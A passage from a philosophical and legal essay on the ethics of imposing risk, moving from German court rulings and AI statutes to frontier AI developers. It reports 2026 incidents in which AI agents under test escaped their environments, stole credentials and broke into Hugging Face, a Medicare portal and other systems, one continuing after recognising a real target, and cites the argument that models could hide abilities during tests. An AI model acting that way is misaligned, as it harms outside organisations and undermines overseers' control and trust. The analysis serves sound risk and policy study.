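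The Constitutional Court upheld the Act. It accepted that authorities could license a reactor even though nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty. But the probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the more serious the potential harm, the lower it had to be. This is a sliding threshold like the one Kagan discusses, though without numbers.

The court relied on the state of knowledge rather than a number. It compared three standards that a legislature can choose. "Generally recognised technical rules" lag behind new developments. The "state of the art" keeps up better, but courts find it harder to establish. "Existing scientific knowledge" requires the greatest effort to keep the rules current, and the court thought it protected people better than fixed limits, which would soon be out of date. The disadvantage is that operators cannot tell from the statute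 how much safety they must provide.

The court also declined to judge the future of breeder technology. Kalkar was a prototype, and building it did not commit Germany to using such reactors on an industrial scale. If later developments cast doubt on the original policy, parliament might have to reconsider it. Nozick would probably approve, since the larger danger depended on a further decision. But this argument depends on the state being able to decide differently after the prototype has been built.

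### A complaint that physicists might destroy the Earth

In 2010 the same court considered a complaint about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva run by the research organisation CERN. Some theories suggested that its collisions could create tiny black holes. The complainant, a German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from the collider, feared that one might grow until it consumed the Earth, perhaps within five years. She wanted Germany, a member of CERN, to press for lower collision energies until empirical evidence had ruled out this danger.

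The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) allowed the complainant to bring her case before any harm had occurred, and even before the ordinary proceedings had finished, since if she was right she would lose everything before they ended. It also accepted in principle much of what her case required. A danger that exists only in theory can, exceptionally, count as an interference with a fundamental right. The greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and a disaster of "apocalyptic" proportions must be practically ruled out according to the current state of science and technology.

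If experts seriously discuss a possible catastrophe, or cannot completely exclude it, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state itself takes part in the dangerous activity, it must stop. A risk that raises no reasonable doubt of this kind is a residual risk, which the court, following *Kalkar*, regards as a burden that all citizens must bear in a society based on science and technology.

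The complaint failed because she had not given a coherent account of the danger. Most physicists ruled out the conditions her scenario required and argued that cosmic rays had always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without harm. Even the minority who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. The court held that a state is not obliged to disprove isolated warnings, because officials would then be unable to distinguish relevant warnings from hypothetical prophecies. An American suit against the collider also failed. *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010) reports that the judge found no "credible threat of harm".

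The German rule answers the problem of tiny chances of enormous harms by requiring evidence for the probability. Before multiplying eight billion deaths by a one-in-a-billion chance, the court would ask what evidence supports the one-in-a-billion figure. If the only reason to believe it is that nobody has shown the chance to be zero, the court would not do the calculation. The rule does not imply that a well-supported one-in-a-billion risk would be acceptable.

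The court lowers the threshold further when many people are in danger, as Steigleder also wants for catastrophic risks. This is harder to reconcile with individual rights, because the number of other victims does not obviously make the complainant's own claim stronger. A lower threshold makes more sense as part of a duty the state owes to everyone at once, which any of them may invoke.

The court also held that the executive must assess scientific disputes, and that judges may check whether its assessment was responsible but may not replace it with their own. A government that has consulted widely and reached a defensible conclusion will therefore usually win, even if its conclusion is mistaken.

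### Does international law already require states to regulate AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle supports preventive measures against the risk of human extinction from AI, which they consider uncertain but not zero. In their formulation, the principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures if delay may have irreversible consequences. They argue that this is a general principle of international law and that it now covers existential risks of any kind, not only environmental ones.

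The right to life gives states a positive duty to protect life. Druzin and colleagues think precaution is an essential part of that duty when threats are grave and large-scale but uncertain. They conclude that states must regulate AI, including its development by private companies.

The least secure step in the argument is treating the precautionary principle as a binding rule of international law. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact legal contours "remain debated". Environmental treaties often mention precaution, but states that accept the principle in particular treaties are not automatically bound by it on every subject. If the principle applied to any risk above zero, it would also have required Germany to act against the collider.

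The argument also relies heavily on precaution. In *Osman* and the Ümraniye case, the question was whether officials knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk. The precautionary principle is meant for cases in which nobody can yet establish such a risk. To combine the principle with this test, a court would have to accept a serious scientific possibility in place of the knowledge it has required so far. The German court came close to this for catastrophes, but only under German constitutional law.

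A more modest argument would rely on the duty to license and supervise dangerous activities. It would need only enough evidence to treat the development of advanced AI as dangerous, not a general precautionary principle. It would be stronger than the collider complaint in one respect, because the warnings about AI are not isolated. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. An opinion survey is still much weaker evidence than the Ümraniye report, which identified the gas, the missing equipment and the likely accident.

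Even a successful argument would leave governments a lot of discretion. The European court gives states a wide margin in difficult technical matters and will not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on them. It might find that a state with no rules for a dangerous technology had breached its duty, but it would be unlikely to order a ban on training large models. The European convention also does not bind the United States or China, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

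### What triggers duties under AI statutes

A legislature can restrict a technology before a court has found it dangerous. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets duties according to risk and bans some uses. Druzin and colleagues object that the Act does not directly address the risk of human extinction. That is true of its wording, but its rules for the most capable general-purpose models apply before any harm occurs.

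These rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure in advance, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure as having systemic risk.

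The provider must then assess and reduce the systemic risks and test the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can call for measures to reduce it. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market.

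New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses computing power to decide which models to cover, but its threshold is higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety protocols and report any safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred.

California's legislature went further by passing the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a mass-casualty attack or similar disaster.

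The triggers have different justifications. Computing power is a rough proxy for capability, and capability for danger, so a harmless model can pass the threshold. This is tolerable for a duty to notify or test, which is a light burden compared with what it might reveal. A revenue threshold reflects what a company can bear, much as the court in *Osman* considered what the police could reasonably do. It does not measure danger, since a small company's model could do as much damage as a large company's. Evidence about a particular model is the best reason for withdrawing it, but that evidence usually becomes available only after the tests that the other triggers require.

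### What the law can settle

These decisions and statutes show that preventive restrictions do not require a prior wrong. The authorities at Ümraniye should have acted before the tip killed anyone, and a company has to test a powerful model even if the model has harmed nobody. The courts also avoid paralysis without setting a numerical threshold for probability, by asking what the authorities had reason to know, how bad the harm could be and how great a burden a precaution would have imposed.

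But an actualist can accept all of this by saying that the state's duty exists to prevent deaths, which would violate rights if someone wrongfully caused them, and that a risk matters only as evidence that a death may occur. The German court's view that a theoretical danger can itself interfere with a fundamental right fits the ex ante view better. However, that ruling gives little support to a general right that private people not impose risks on each other, because the court treated such interference as exceptional and was describing a right against the state.

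Negligence law supports the opposite view because it requires damage. Yet the police may stop a careless driver before he hits anyone, and the two rules are consistent if the justification for preventing an act does not depend on whether the act wrongs somebody.

Legal duties also have practical purposes that moral rights may not share. A company that fails to notify the Commission about a model breaks the law even if the model is safe. The duty is useful because regulators cannot tell in advance which models are safe, but breaching it does not show that the company put anyone at risk.

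## Whether training and deploying frontier AI puts others at risk

Whether a company endangers people is a separate question from whether it obeys AI statutes. A developer of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, imposes a risk on outsiders if its actions make harm to them more likely and they have not agreed to bear that risk. As in the roulette case, the likelihood of harm depends on the evidence the developer has or could easily have gathered.

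Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares releasing a new model to a taxi ride. The driver reaches a bridge that is starting to lift and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks AI companies have even more reason for restraint, because far more lives are at stake and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of disaster. His comparison concerns release, but a model can affect outsiders long before it is released.

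### Training and testing

During training, a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. If the model only predicts text on the developer's own computers, it is hard to see whom the training endangers. On Nozick's principle, others may not stop an act merely because the agent might later do something wrong, such as release a dangerous model. But *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks begin during development, because someone could steal the model or it could escape the developer's control. Neither danger depends on a later decision by the developer.

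Developers also train and test *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks by running programs or visiting websites. An agent can harm outsiders before anyone decides to release it, as several did in 2026.

The most serious case happened over a weekend in mid-July. OpenAI (2026) reported that it was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, without some of the safeguards it uses for the public, when the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They also got into four accounts on other services. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but on 16 July it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data.

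OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents, the earliest from April, in which models under test broke into three organisations' systems. In the worst, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's data. In another, harmful software published by a model ran on 15 outside systems, and the model entered a security company's systems with credentials it had stolen. In the third, a model broke into a company's online application. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

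On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says this happened during internal training and evaluation. In a notice to the agency that runs Medicare, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the company wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI added that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Officials rated the impact as low and took the portal offline.

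OpenAI recorded the breach by 12 August but did not notify the agency until 10 September. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended.

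Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found that six, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. A single run therefore posed a very small risk to outsiders, but a developer that carries out that many should expect at least one break-in. The rate is only a rough guide because four of the six runs affected the same organisation.

### Internal use, release and open weights

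After testing a model, a company may use it for its own work before releasing it. Kierans and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that companies might do this for long periods, using AI systems to help build their successors while human oversight declines. Such a system may have wider permissions than a released one, and regulators may not know it exists. None of the 2026 incidents above clearly belongs to this stage, so the case that internal use is dangerous relies more on argument than on experience.

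Releasing a model to customers exposes many more people to its effects, but each use may be safer than a test. Anthropic says the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked what its models did in the three incidents. Häggström replies that no finite number of tests can cover every situation that a released model will meet. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, for instance, people kept discovering new capabilities for months. A company that finds a problem after release can still change its safeguards or withdraw the model.

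Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers and try to remove its safeguards. When releasing weights, the developer therefore has to consider everything that anyone might do with them, including years later.

Open weights can also protect people. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, instead. An estimate of the risk should account for the harms a release would prevent, although one defender's experience does not show that open weights make people safer overall.

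### Why small breaches do not establish a risk of catastrophe

The 2026 incidents showed that agents can reach third parties before release, sometimes against their developers' wishes. A catastrophe would require much more. An AI system would have to be capable of enormous damage and either pursue it or help someone who wanted it, and people would have to fail to stop it in time.

The incidents give little direct evidence about these conditions. OpenAI concluded that its models were narrowly focused on solving the test, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion. A city's record of small kitchen fires is not enough to estimate how likely the whole city is to burn down, because a large fire also depends on the wind, the buildings and the fire brigade.

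But the incidents are still relevant. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%, and thinks break-ins like these are twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as they are if it isn't. She should then raise her estimate to about 6%. If she thinks they are equally likely either way, she should leave it at 3%. So people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about how much they learned from the same events.

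### Users, systems and rival developers

When a customer uses a model to commit a crime, the customer makes the final decision. The developer cannot know which customer will do this, but it can foresee that some will. Suppose one customer in a million would try to poison someone, and the model raises his chance of success from 1% to 3%. A developer with 50 million customers should expect 50 attempts and one extra death. On the ex ante view, the risk that the developer imposes on each intended victim is the additional two percentage points.

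Kierans and colleagues compare AI developers to nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators failed to take adequate security measures. Thomson's version of the actualist view might imply that, once someone has died, a developer is responsible even if its security was adequate. She thinks the man who remarked on the heat infringed the mailman's claim, so she could hardly excuse a developer merely because a customer made the final decision. An actualist who requires fault would ask whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable.

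When a system acts against instructions, there may be no human wrongdoer except the developer. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its models "took actions we did not intend". This suggests that OpenAI did not aim to harm anyone, but it may still have put people at risk, as a driver who reads his phone endangers pedestrians without intending to hit them. If OpenAI were not responsible for its agents' conduct, presumably nobody would be, because few people think that an AI system owes duties to those it harms.

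What OpenAI could have foreseen matters more. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that it missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. This makes the July break-in much harder to excuse than if it had been a complete surprise. Outside investigators have not checked the whole history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

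Anthropic's incidents were different because the company had told its models they had no internet access. In fact, a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that helped run the tests, had left the connection open. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than a failure in the models, although one model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Both firms could have checked the connection, so each contributed to the risk.

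Such risks are now easier to foresee. On 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government intelligence agency, warned that AI agents may find shortcuts that achieve an objective but conflict with the user's intentions. A developer that runs a badly contained agent after warnings like this imposes a greater evidence-relative risk than it would have by running the same agent a few years ago.

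Developers can also say that if they stopped, their rivals would build the same systems. Suppose five people are queuing to play Russian roulette on Target, and they have agreed that only one will play. The first in the queue can truthfully say that if he leaves, the next will take his place and Target will face the same risk. This still seems a poor excuse, because his duty to Target concerns what *he* does to her. A side constraint holds even when violating it would prevent violations by other people, so it should also hold when violating it would not change the total number of violations.

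The excuse does raise a problem for McCarthy, who measures an infringement by the burden it places on the person at risk. That burden is zero if it is how much worse off the player makes Target than she would otherwise have been. A defender of the ex ante view should instead measure the risk that comes from the player's own act. Contractualists can reply more easily that Target could reasonably reject a principle that lets anyone impose a risk that others would impose anyway, since all five people could appeal to it.

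The excuse also assumes that one company's choices do not affect the others. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the surveyed experts ranked competition between developers among the most severe risks from AI. A company that keeps competing may pressure its rivals to hurry, and so make the situation it cites as an excuse more dangerous.

A better argument for training and deploying frontier AI is that a careful company makes everyone safer by keeping ahead of careless ones. If this is true, the people put at risk also benefit, which could justify infringing a right that isn't absolute, but not crossing an absolute side constraint. Every company has reasons to think of itself as the careful one, so outsiders should want evidence beyond the company's own opinion.

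### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 kinds of risk for the five years to late 2030. Catastrophic harm included, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

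The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carry on as they are. Assuming practical safety measures, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%. Saeri and colleagues also cite a roughly 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century, an estimate from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting competition held in 2022. Häggström puts the existential risk much higher, well into double digits.

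| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities | To late 2030 | 21.5% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts | Catastrophe from competition between developers | To late 2030 | 16.6% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Human extinction from AI | This century | About 3% |
| Häggström, personal judgement | Existential catastrophe from AI | Not specified | Well into double digits |

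The two Delphi figures in the table assume that no new safety measures are taken up. They are consistent with the tournament's 3%, because a loss of $100 billion is far less serious than extinction. An expert could think an expensive cyberattack quite likely and a million deaths very unlikely, and still report a high chance of catastrophe. We also cannot add up the 24 estimates, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

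The Delphi figures are also averages, which can hide disagreement. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the average is 10%, although none of them believes it. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, but this range describes uncertainty about the panel's average, not about what will happen. They say that the numbers summarise expert belief rather than real-world frequencies. None of the estimates measures the risk from any one company or model.

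### Acting on a judgement

An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past journeys, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. On the actualist view, this lack of data does not affect whether anyone's right against harm has been infringed, but actualists still need a probability to decide which acts to prevent. Expert judgement may be the best evidence they have.

The ex ante view depends more on the estimate, because the alleged wrong is imposing the risk. But it does not always need a precise number. A 3% chance of death is about the same as Russian roulette with one bullet in 33 chambers, and nobody could justify that game by saying that the true number of chambers might be 20 or 50. Even if the 3% were divided equally among 1,000 releases, each would expose everyone to 30 times the risk that McCarthy's Sunday driver imposes on Jones. If the total risk were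 0.1%, each release would be no more dangerous to Jones than the drive. So precision matters most when the estimate is close to a threshold, or when the benefits nearly balance the risk.

This reasoning assumes that the experts' opinions are good evidence. We trust weather forecasters partly because we can compare their forecasts with the weather. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting AI catastrophes, so we have to rely more on an expert's reasons than on her probability estimate. Häggström's main reasons are that machines could come to surpass humans in the abilities relevant to taking over the world, and that such machines might have goals that conflict with human welfare. Someone who rejects either premise can reasonably accept a much lower probability of catastrophe.

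Contractualists who discount a person's complaint by the chance of harm also need an estimate of that chance. For extinction, as for the reservoir, the ex ante and ex post versions of contractualism give the same result. People may also have a complaint that does not depend on the estimate, because they can object to a principle that lets companies impose risks of unknown size without making a serious effort to measure them.

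In Martin Smith's theory, the risk of a harm depends on whether it would need a special explanation, not on its probability. After the events of 2026, another break-in by a badly contained agent would hardly need one. A global catastrophe still might, unless harmful goals normally result from how developers train these systems, which is one of the main points in dispute.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

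Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. He compares them to the scientists who prepared the first nuclear test in 1945. Three physicists studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it very probably would not but that more work was highly desirable. The test went ahead. Scientists now know that ignition was impossible, so the people in charge were like Shooter when nobody knows the revolver is jammed, except that everyone on Earth was in Target's position.

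There are good reasons to put the burden on developers. They choose to build the systems, expect to profit from them and know more about them than outsiders do. Kierans and colleagues point out that the companies' secrecy makes their safety claims hard to check. The experts in the Delphi study assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to public authorities, but considered users and the general public the most vulnerable.

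Nobody can prove that a technology carries no risk. The German court's treatment of the collider complaint suggests a more reasonable rule than requiring such proof. Critics would first have to give a coherent account of the danger and some evidence for it. The developer would then have to show that the risk was acceptably low, with stronger evidence for worse harms. The 2026 incidents plainly meet the critics' burden for break-ins during testing. The evidence for catastrophe is weaker, but experts have described possible mechanisms and many of them take the danger seriously. This seems enough to require developers to show that the risk is acceptably low, though not to establish any particular probability.

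The burden of proof should also depend on what the evidence is for. Someone who wants a company punished for wronging people should have to prove that it did. A company that wants permission to do something dangerous should have to support its claim of safety, even though it has done nothing wrong, as a drug company must before selling a new medicine.

Testing alone may not supply the evidence developers need. Häggström argues that a sufficiently capable model could hide its abilities during a test, so testers would have to know they could trust the model before they could trust the result. Tests can also endanger outsiders, as Hugging Face discovered, so a developer should have to show that the test environment is secure before testing a model's ability to attack computers. The developer would need less evidence to run a brief test that it can stop at once than to publish the model's weights,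 which it could never take back.

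## Which restrictions on frontier AI each view supports

Asking developers to show that a risk is acceptably low leaves open how low is low enough, and who may accept the risk on everyone else's behalf. Häggström doesn't require the risk to be zero. He would not object if his taxi driver proposed a manoeuvre with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, because he takes a bigger risk whenever he crosses a street. Crossing a street even has some chance of starting a global catastrophe, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to a world war.

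Häggström is less sure about a release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. That would cause 8,000 expected deaths, an enormous toll for one product, but he won't condemn it on that ground alone because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses. He also discusses the "Faust parameter", computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest chance of extinction that someone would accept from AI development. Aaronson's own is 2%, because he hopes AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but says it is far below the present risk.

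A Faust parameter describes one person's attitude to risk. Aaronson may accept a 2% chance of death for himself, as a volunteer may accept radiation, but his acceptance doesn't permit anyone to impose that risk on his neighbours.

### Adding up the releases

If 2% is acceptable for one model, it would seem to be acceptable for the next one too, and for every rival company's models. Häggström warns that after a few dozen releases, humanity would then more likely be extinct than alive. As an illustration, suppose that each release has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of 35 releases does so is

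1 − (1 − 0.02)^35 ≈ 0.51

Nobody has shown that any actual release carries a 2% risk, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the risks are independent. Suppose instead that the harm depends entirely on one unknown fact, such as whether the training method that all the companies use produces harmful goals. If there is a 2% chance that it does, and the first release would reveal it, the total risk from 35 releases is still 2%. The actual risks probably fall somewhere between these two cases. A long run of harmless releases is good evidence about similar models, but weaker evidence about a much more capable one.

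If the risks are independent, 35 equally risky releases could each carry only about a 0.058% risk, or 1 in 1,700, to keep the total at 2%. A company can't apply that limit alone, because it doesn't know how many models its rivals will release or how dangerous they will be. So anyone who wants to limit the total risk that people bear has a reason to want a public authority to divide the permitted risk among companies, even if every company is honest about its own share.

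### Whose consent a developer needs

Häggström finds it plausible at first glance that a company may not risk his life without his informed consent, the standard doctors have to meet. But an AI developer would need consent from eight billion people rather than one patient. Hansson thinks that informed consent requires giving each person a veto, because otherwise people can't opt out. If everyone had a veto, though, one objector could stop any airline, power station or vaccine factory. Häggström accepts that technological progress would then stop.

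He therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. He thinks no such election has taken place. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström says it is reasonable to ask for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

But a majority can't waive somebody else's right. If Target shared the house with four people and three of them voted to let Shooter play, Shooter would still wrong her. So Häggström's majority doesn't consent on the minority's behalf. It is better to treat the vote as a fair way of choosing which risks people may impose on one another, given that nobody can avoid them all. Rights would still limit the choice. A majority could reasonably approve a small risk that everyone shares and can expect to gain from, but not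 a 10% risk of death to a minority for the majority's own convenience.

No institution could hold such a vote at present, and the companies answer mainly to American and Chinese law, although the people at risk live everywhere. Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years on controlling advanced systems before he resigned, makes a more practical demand in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He thinks anyone making a decision that risks disaster should seek the broadest legitimate authority the circumstances allow, and should at least involve people who have no money or power at stake.

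### Overwhelming evidence of benefit

Saunders also proposes that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. The developer would have to write a case that includes the costs to the rest of society and examines the benefits as rigorously as the risks, then submit it to independent reviewers. Benefits of 1.1 times the costs would not be enough, but he suggests that ten times might be, if the developer is confident that its estimates aren't wrong by a factor of ten.

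This test is demanding when the possible harm is extinction. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone means eight million expected deaths, so a tenfold margin would require the release to save about 80 million lives. If the true risk were 1 in 100, the release would only break even. Saunders thinks 1 in 1,000 would probably have been too high even for the first nuclear test, which the American government carried out during a world war.

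Saunders ranks the kinds of evidence a developer might offer. Mathematical proof would be best, but he thinks it impossible for AI, because nobody can specify the risks mathematically. A safety case ranks lower. This is an argument, supported by tests and accepted by the scientific community, that a system can't behave dangerously. Patching a system that has behaved dangerously, without understanding why it did, ranks near the bottom. Saunders considers this unacceptable where a catastrophe is possible, since the developer can't know how many similar problems remain. By that standard, a company that only closed the gap through which its agents escaped would have done little to show that its next test was safe.

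Saunders describes his principles as closer to rule consequentialism, which asks what rules it would be good for people to follow, than to judging each act by its consequences. Neither approach is a theory of rights, and his test lets benefits to some people outweigh risks to others, as in the example of the factory with a million customers. A defender of the ex ante view would ask whether the people who bear the risk also receive the benefits, and would reject some risks however large the total benefit. But she could adopt his requirements about evidence unchanged. She measures risk by the evidence that a developer has or could easily get, so carelessness about evidence is part of what makes imposing the risk wrong.

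### Risks that nobody could pay for

Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, offers an argument meant for people who distrust government. If a company keeps the profits when its gamble succeeds but other people bear the losses when it fails, Soares regards this as an indirect, probabilistic form of theft. He concludes that a society that forbids stealing should also stop people from imposing risks that they have neither the money nor the insurance to cover.

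Ordinary insurance can cover many large losses. If a hundred people each have a 1% chance of causing damage worth ten times what they own, they can pool their money and pay for the one accident they should expect. Insurance doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim and an insurer would therefore sell a policy very cheaply. Soares concludes that a company that creates such a risk should immediately pay the people it endangers, which amounts to McCarthy's Direct Payment rule applied to everyone on Earth.

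Suppose that a life is worth $10 million and a company imposes a 1% risk of death on each of eight billion people. It would owe each person $100,000, or $800 trillion altogether, which is several times what the world produces in a year. If the risk were one in a million, it would owe each person $10, or $80 billion in total. That is a huge sum, but close to the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

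The $100,000 is almost certainly too low for many people, since people demand more money per unit of risk as the risk grows. The total owed also depends on a probability that nobody can measure, so whoever chose the estimate would in effect decide whether the industry could exist. And a company might offer the people it endangers a share of the wealth it hopes to create, which would cost it nothing today and wouldn't change how it behaved. Soares accepts that some payment could take this form, but doesn't claim to have a workable scheme.

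An actualist would reject the comparison with theft, because someone who faces a risk but is never harmed has lost nothing. A better comparison for the actualist is driving without insurance. An uninsured driver who has no accident takes nothing from anyone, but the law may still stop him because any victim would probably go unpaid. That supports the same demand on AI companies without assuming a right against risk. Either version of the argument forbids gambles whose losses nobody could cover, so for large risks of extinction it supports prohibition. Soares himself favours a worldwide halt, enforced by governments, until people understand what they are building, though he would have preferred a solution that didn't rely on states.

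### Surgery instead of roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that the people superintelligence puts at risk could also gain more from it than anyone has ever gained from a technology. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

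In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Building it with a probability *x* of killing everyone at once raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to about 33%. Bostrom also builds more realistic models, in which waiting makes the technology safer, people care less about the distant future, and each extra year of life matters less than the one before. In these models it is often best to wait, but usually for months or a few years instead of decades.

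Häggström's main reply is that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks most people would be appalled if someone asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000, and that overriding them for their own good would be an extreme kind of paternalism. The surgery comparison supports him, because a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who agrees to it but not on one who refuses, even if refusing is foolish. Building frontier AI would be like operating on the patient's whole family and every stranger in the city as well, whether or not they agreed.

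Bostrom says that his models leave out future generations and do not by themselves support any particular policy, so leaving out consent isn't an error in his calculation. But the calculation can't show that a project is permissible without a theory of what people may do to each other. He also notes that *x* can be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. The model then treats a project that is certain to kill 97% of people the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everybody. A theory with side constraints would forbid the first project outright, however long the survivors lived.

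Ex ante contractualists approved Vaccine 2 because it was a good bet for each child, so they have more trouble answering him. Superintelligence might be a good bet for each person too, and some people would lose far more than others from waiting. Suppose a launch today has a 10% chance of killing everyone, one in ten years has a 2% chance, and success at either time means a very long life. A woman of 20 has a 99% chance of surviving the ten years, and a woman of 90 has a 10% chance.

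| | Chance of a very long life if launched today | If launched in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Woman of 20 | 90% | about 97% |
| Woman of 90 | 90% | about 10% |

The younger woman's complaint against launching today amounts to seven percentage points, and the older woman's complaint against waiting amounts to 80. Contractualists compare complaints one at a time, so on these figures they would side with the older woman even if young people outnumbered old ones a hundred to one. Bostrom likewise thinks that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving priority to the worst off strengthens the case for launching sooner.

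One answer is that dying of old age violates no right. Thomson thinks people have a claim not to be killed but no claim to be saved. On that view, the older woman can't demand that a company risk killing the younger one to save her. A contractualist could adopt a similar principle, but she would have to show that the older woman, who has a great deal to lose, couldn't reasonably reject it. The figures also depend on the assumption that a successful launch would produce cures in time and that ordinary people would receive them. Someone who doubts this should give the complaint against waiting much less weight. I don't expect the doubt to remove the complaint entirely, and a case for restriction that ignored people who are dying now would be incomplete.

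### The freedom of developers and users

Developers own their computers and data centres, and researchers have a right to pursue their questions, but these rights protect what people do with their own things and ideas only until they endanger others. Owning a revolver doesn't entitle Shooter to play with it at Target's bedside, and a medical researcher may not secretly irradiate people to answer her questions. These rights still affect how a government should restrict AI. A limit on the largest training runs leaves almost all research untouched. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares also want a ban on studying better algorithms. That ban would stop people from thinking and writing about a subject, so it needs a much stronger justification.

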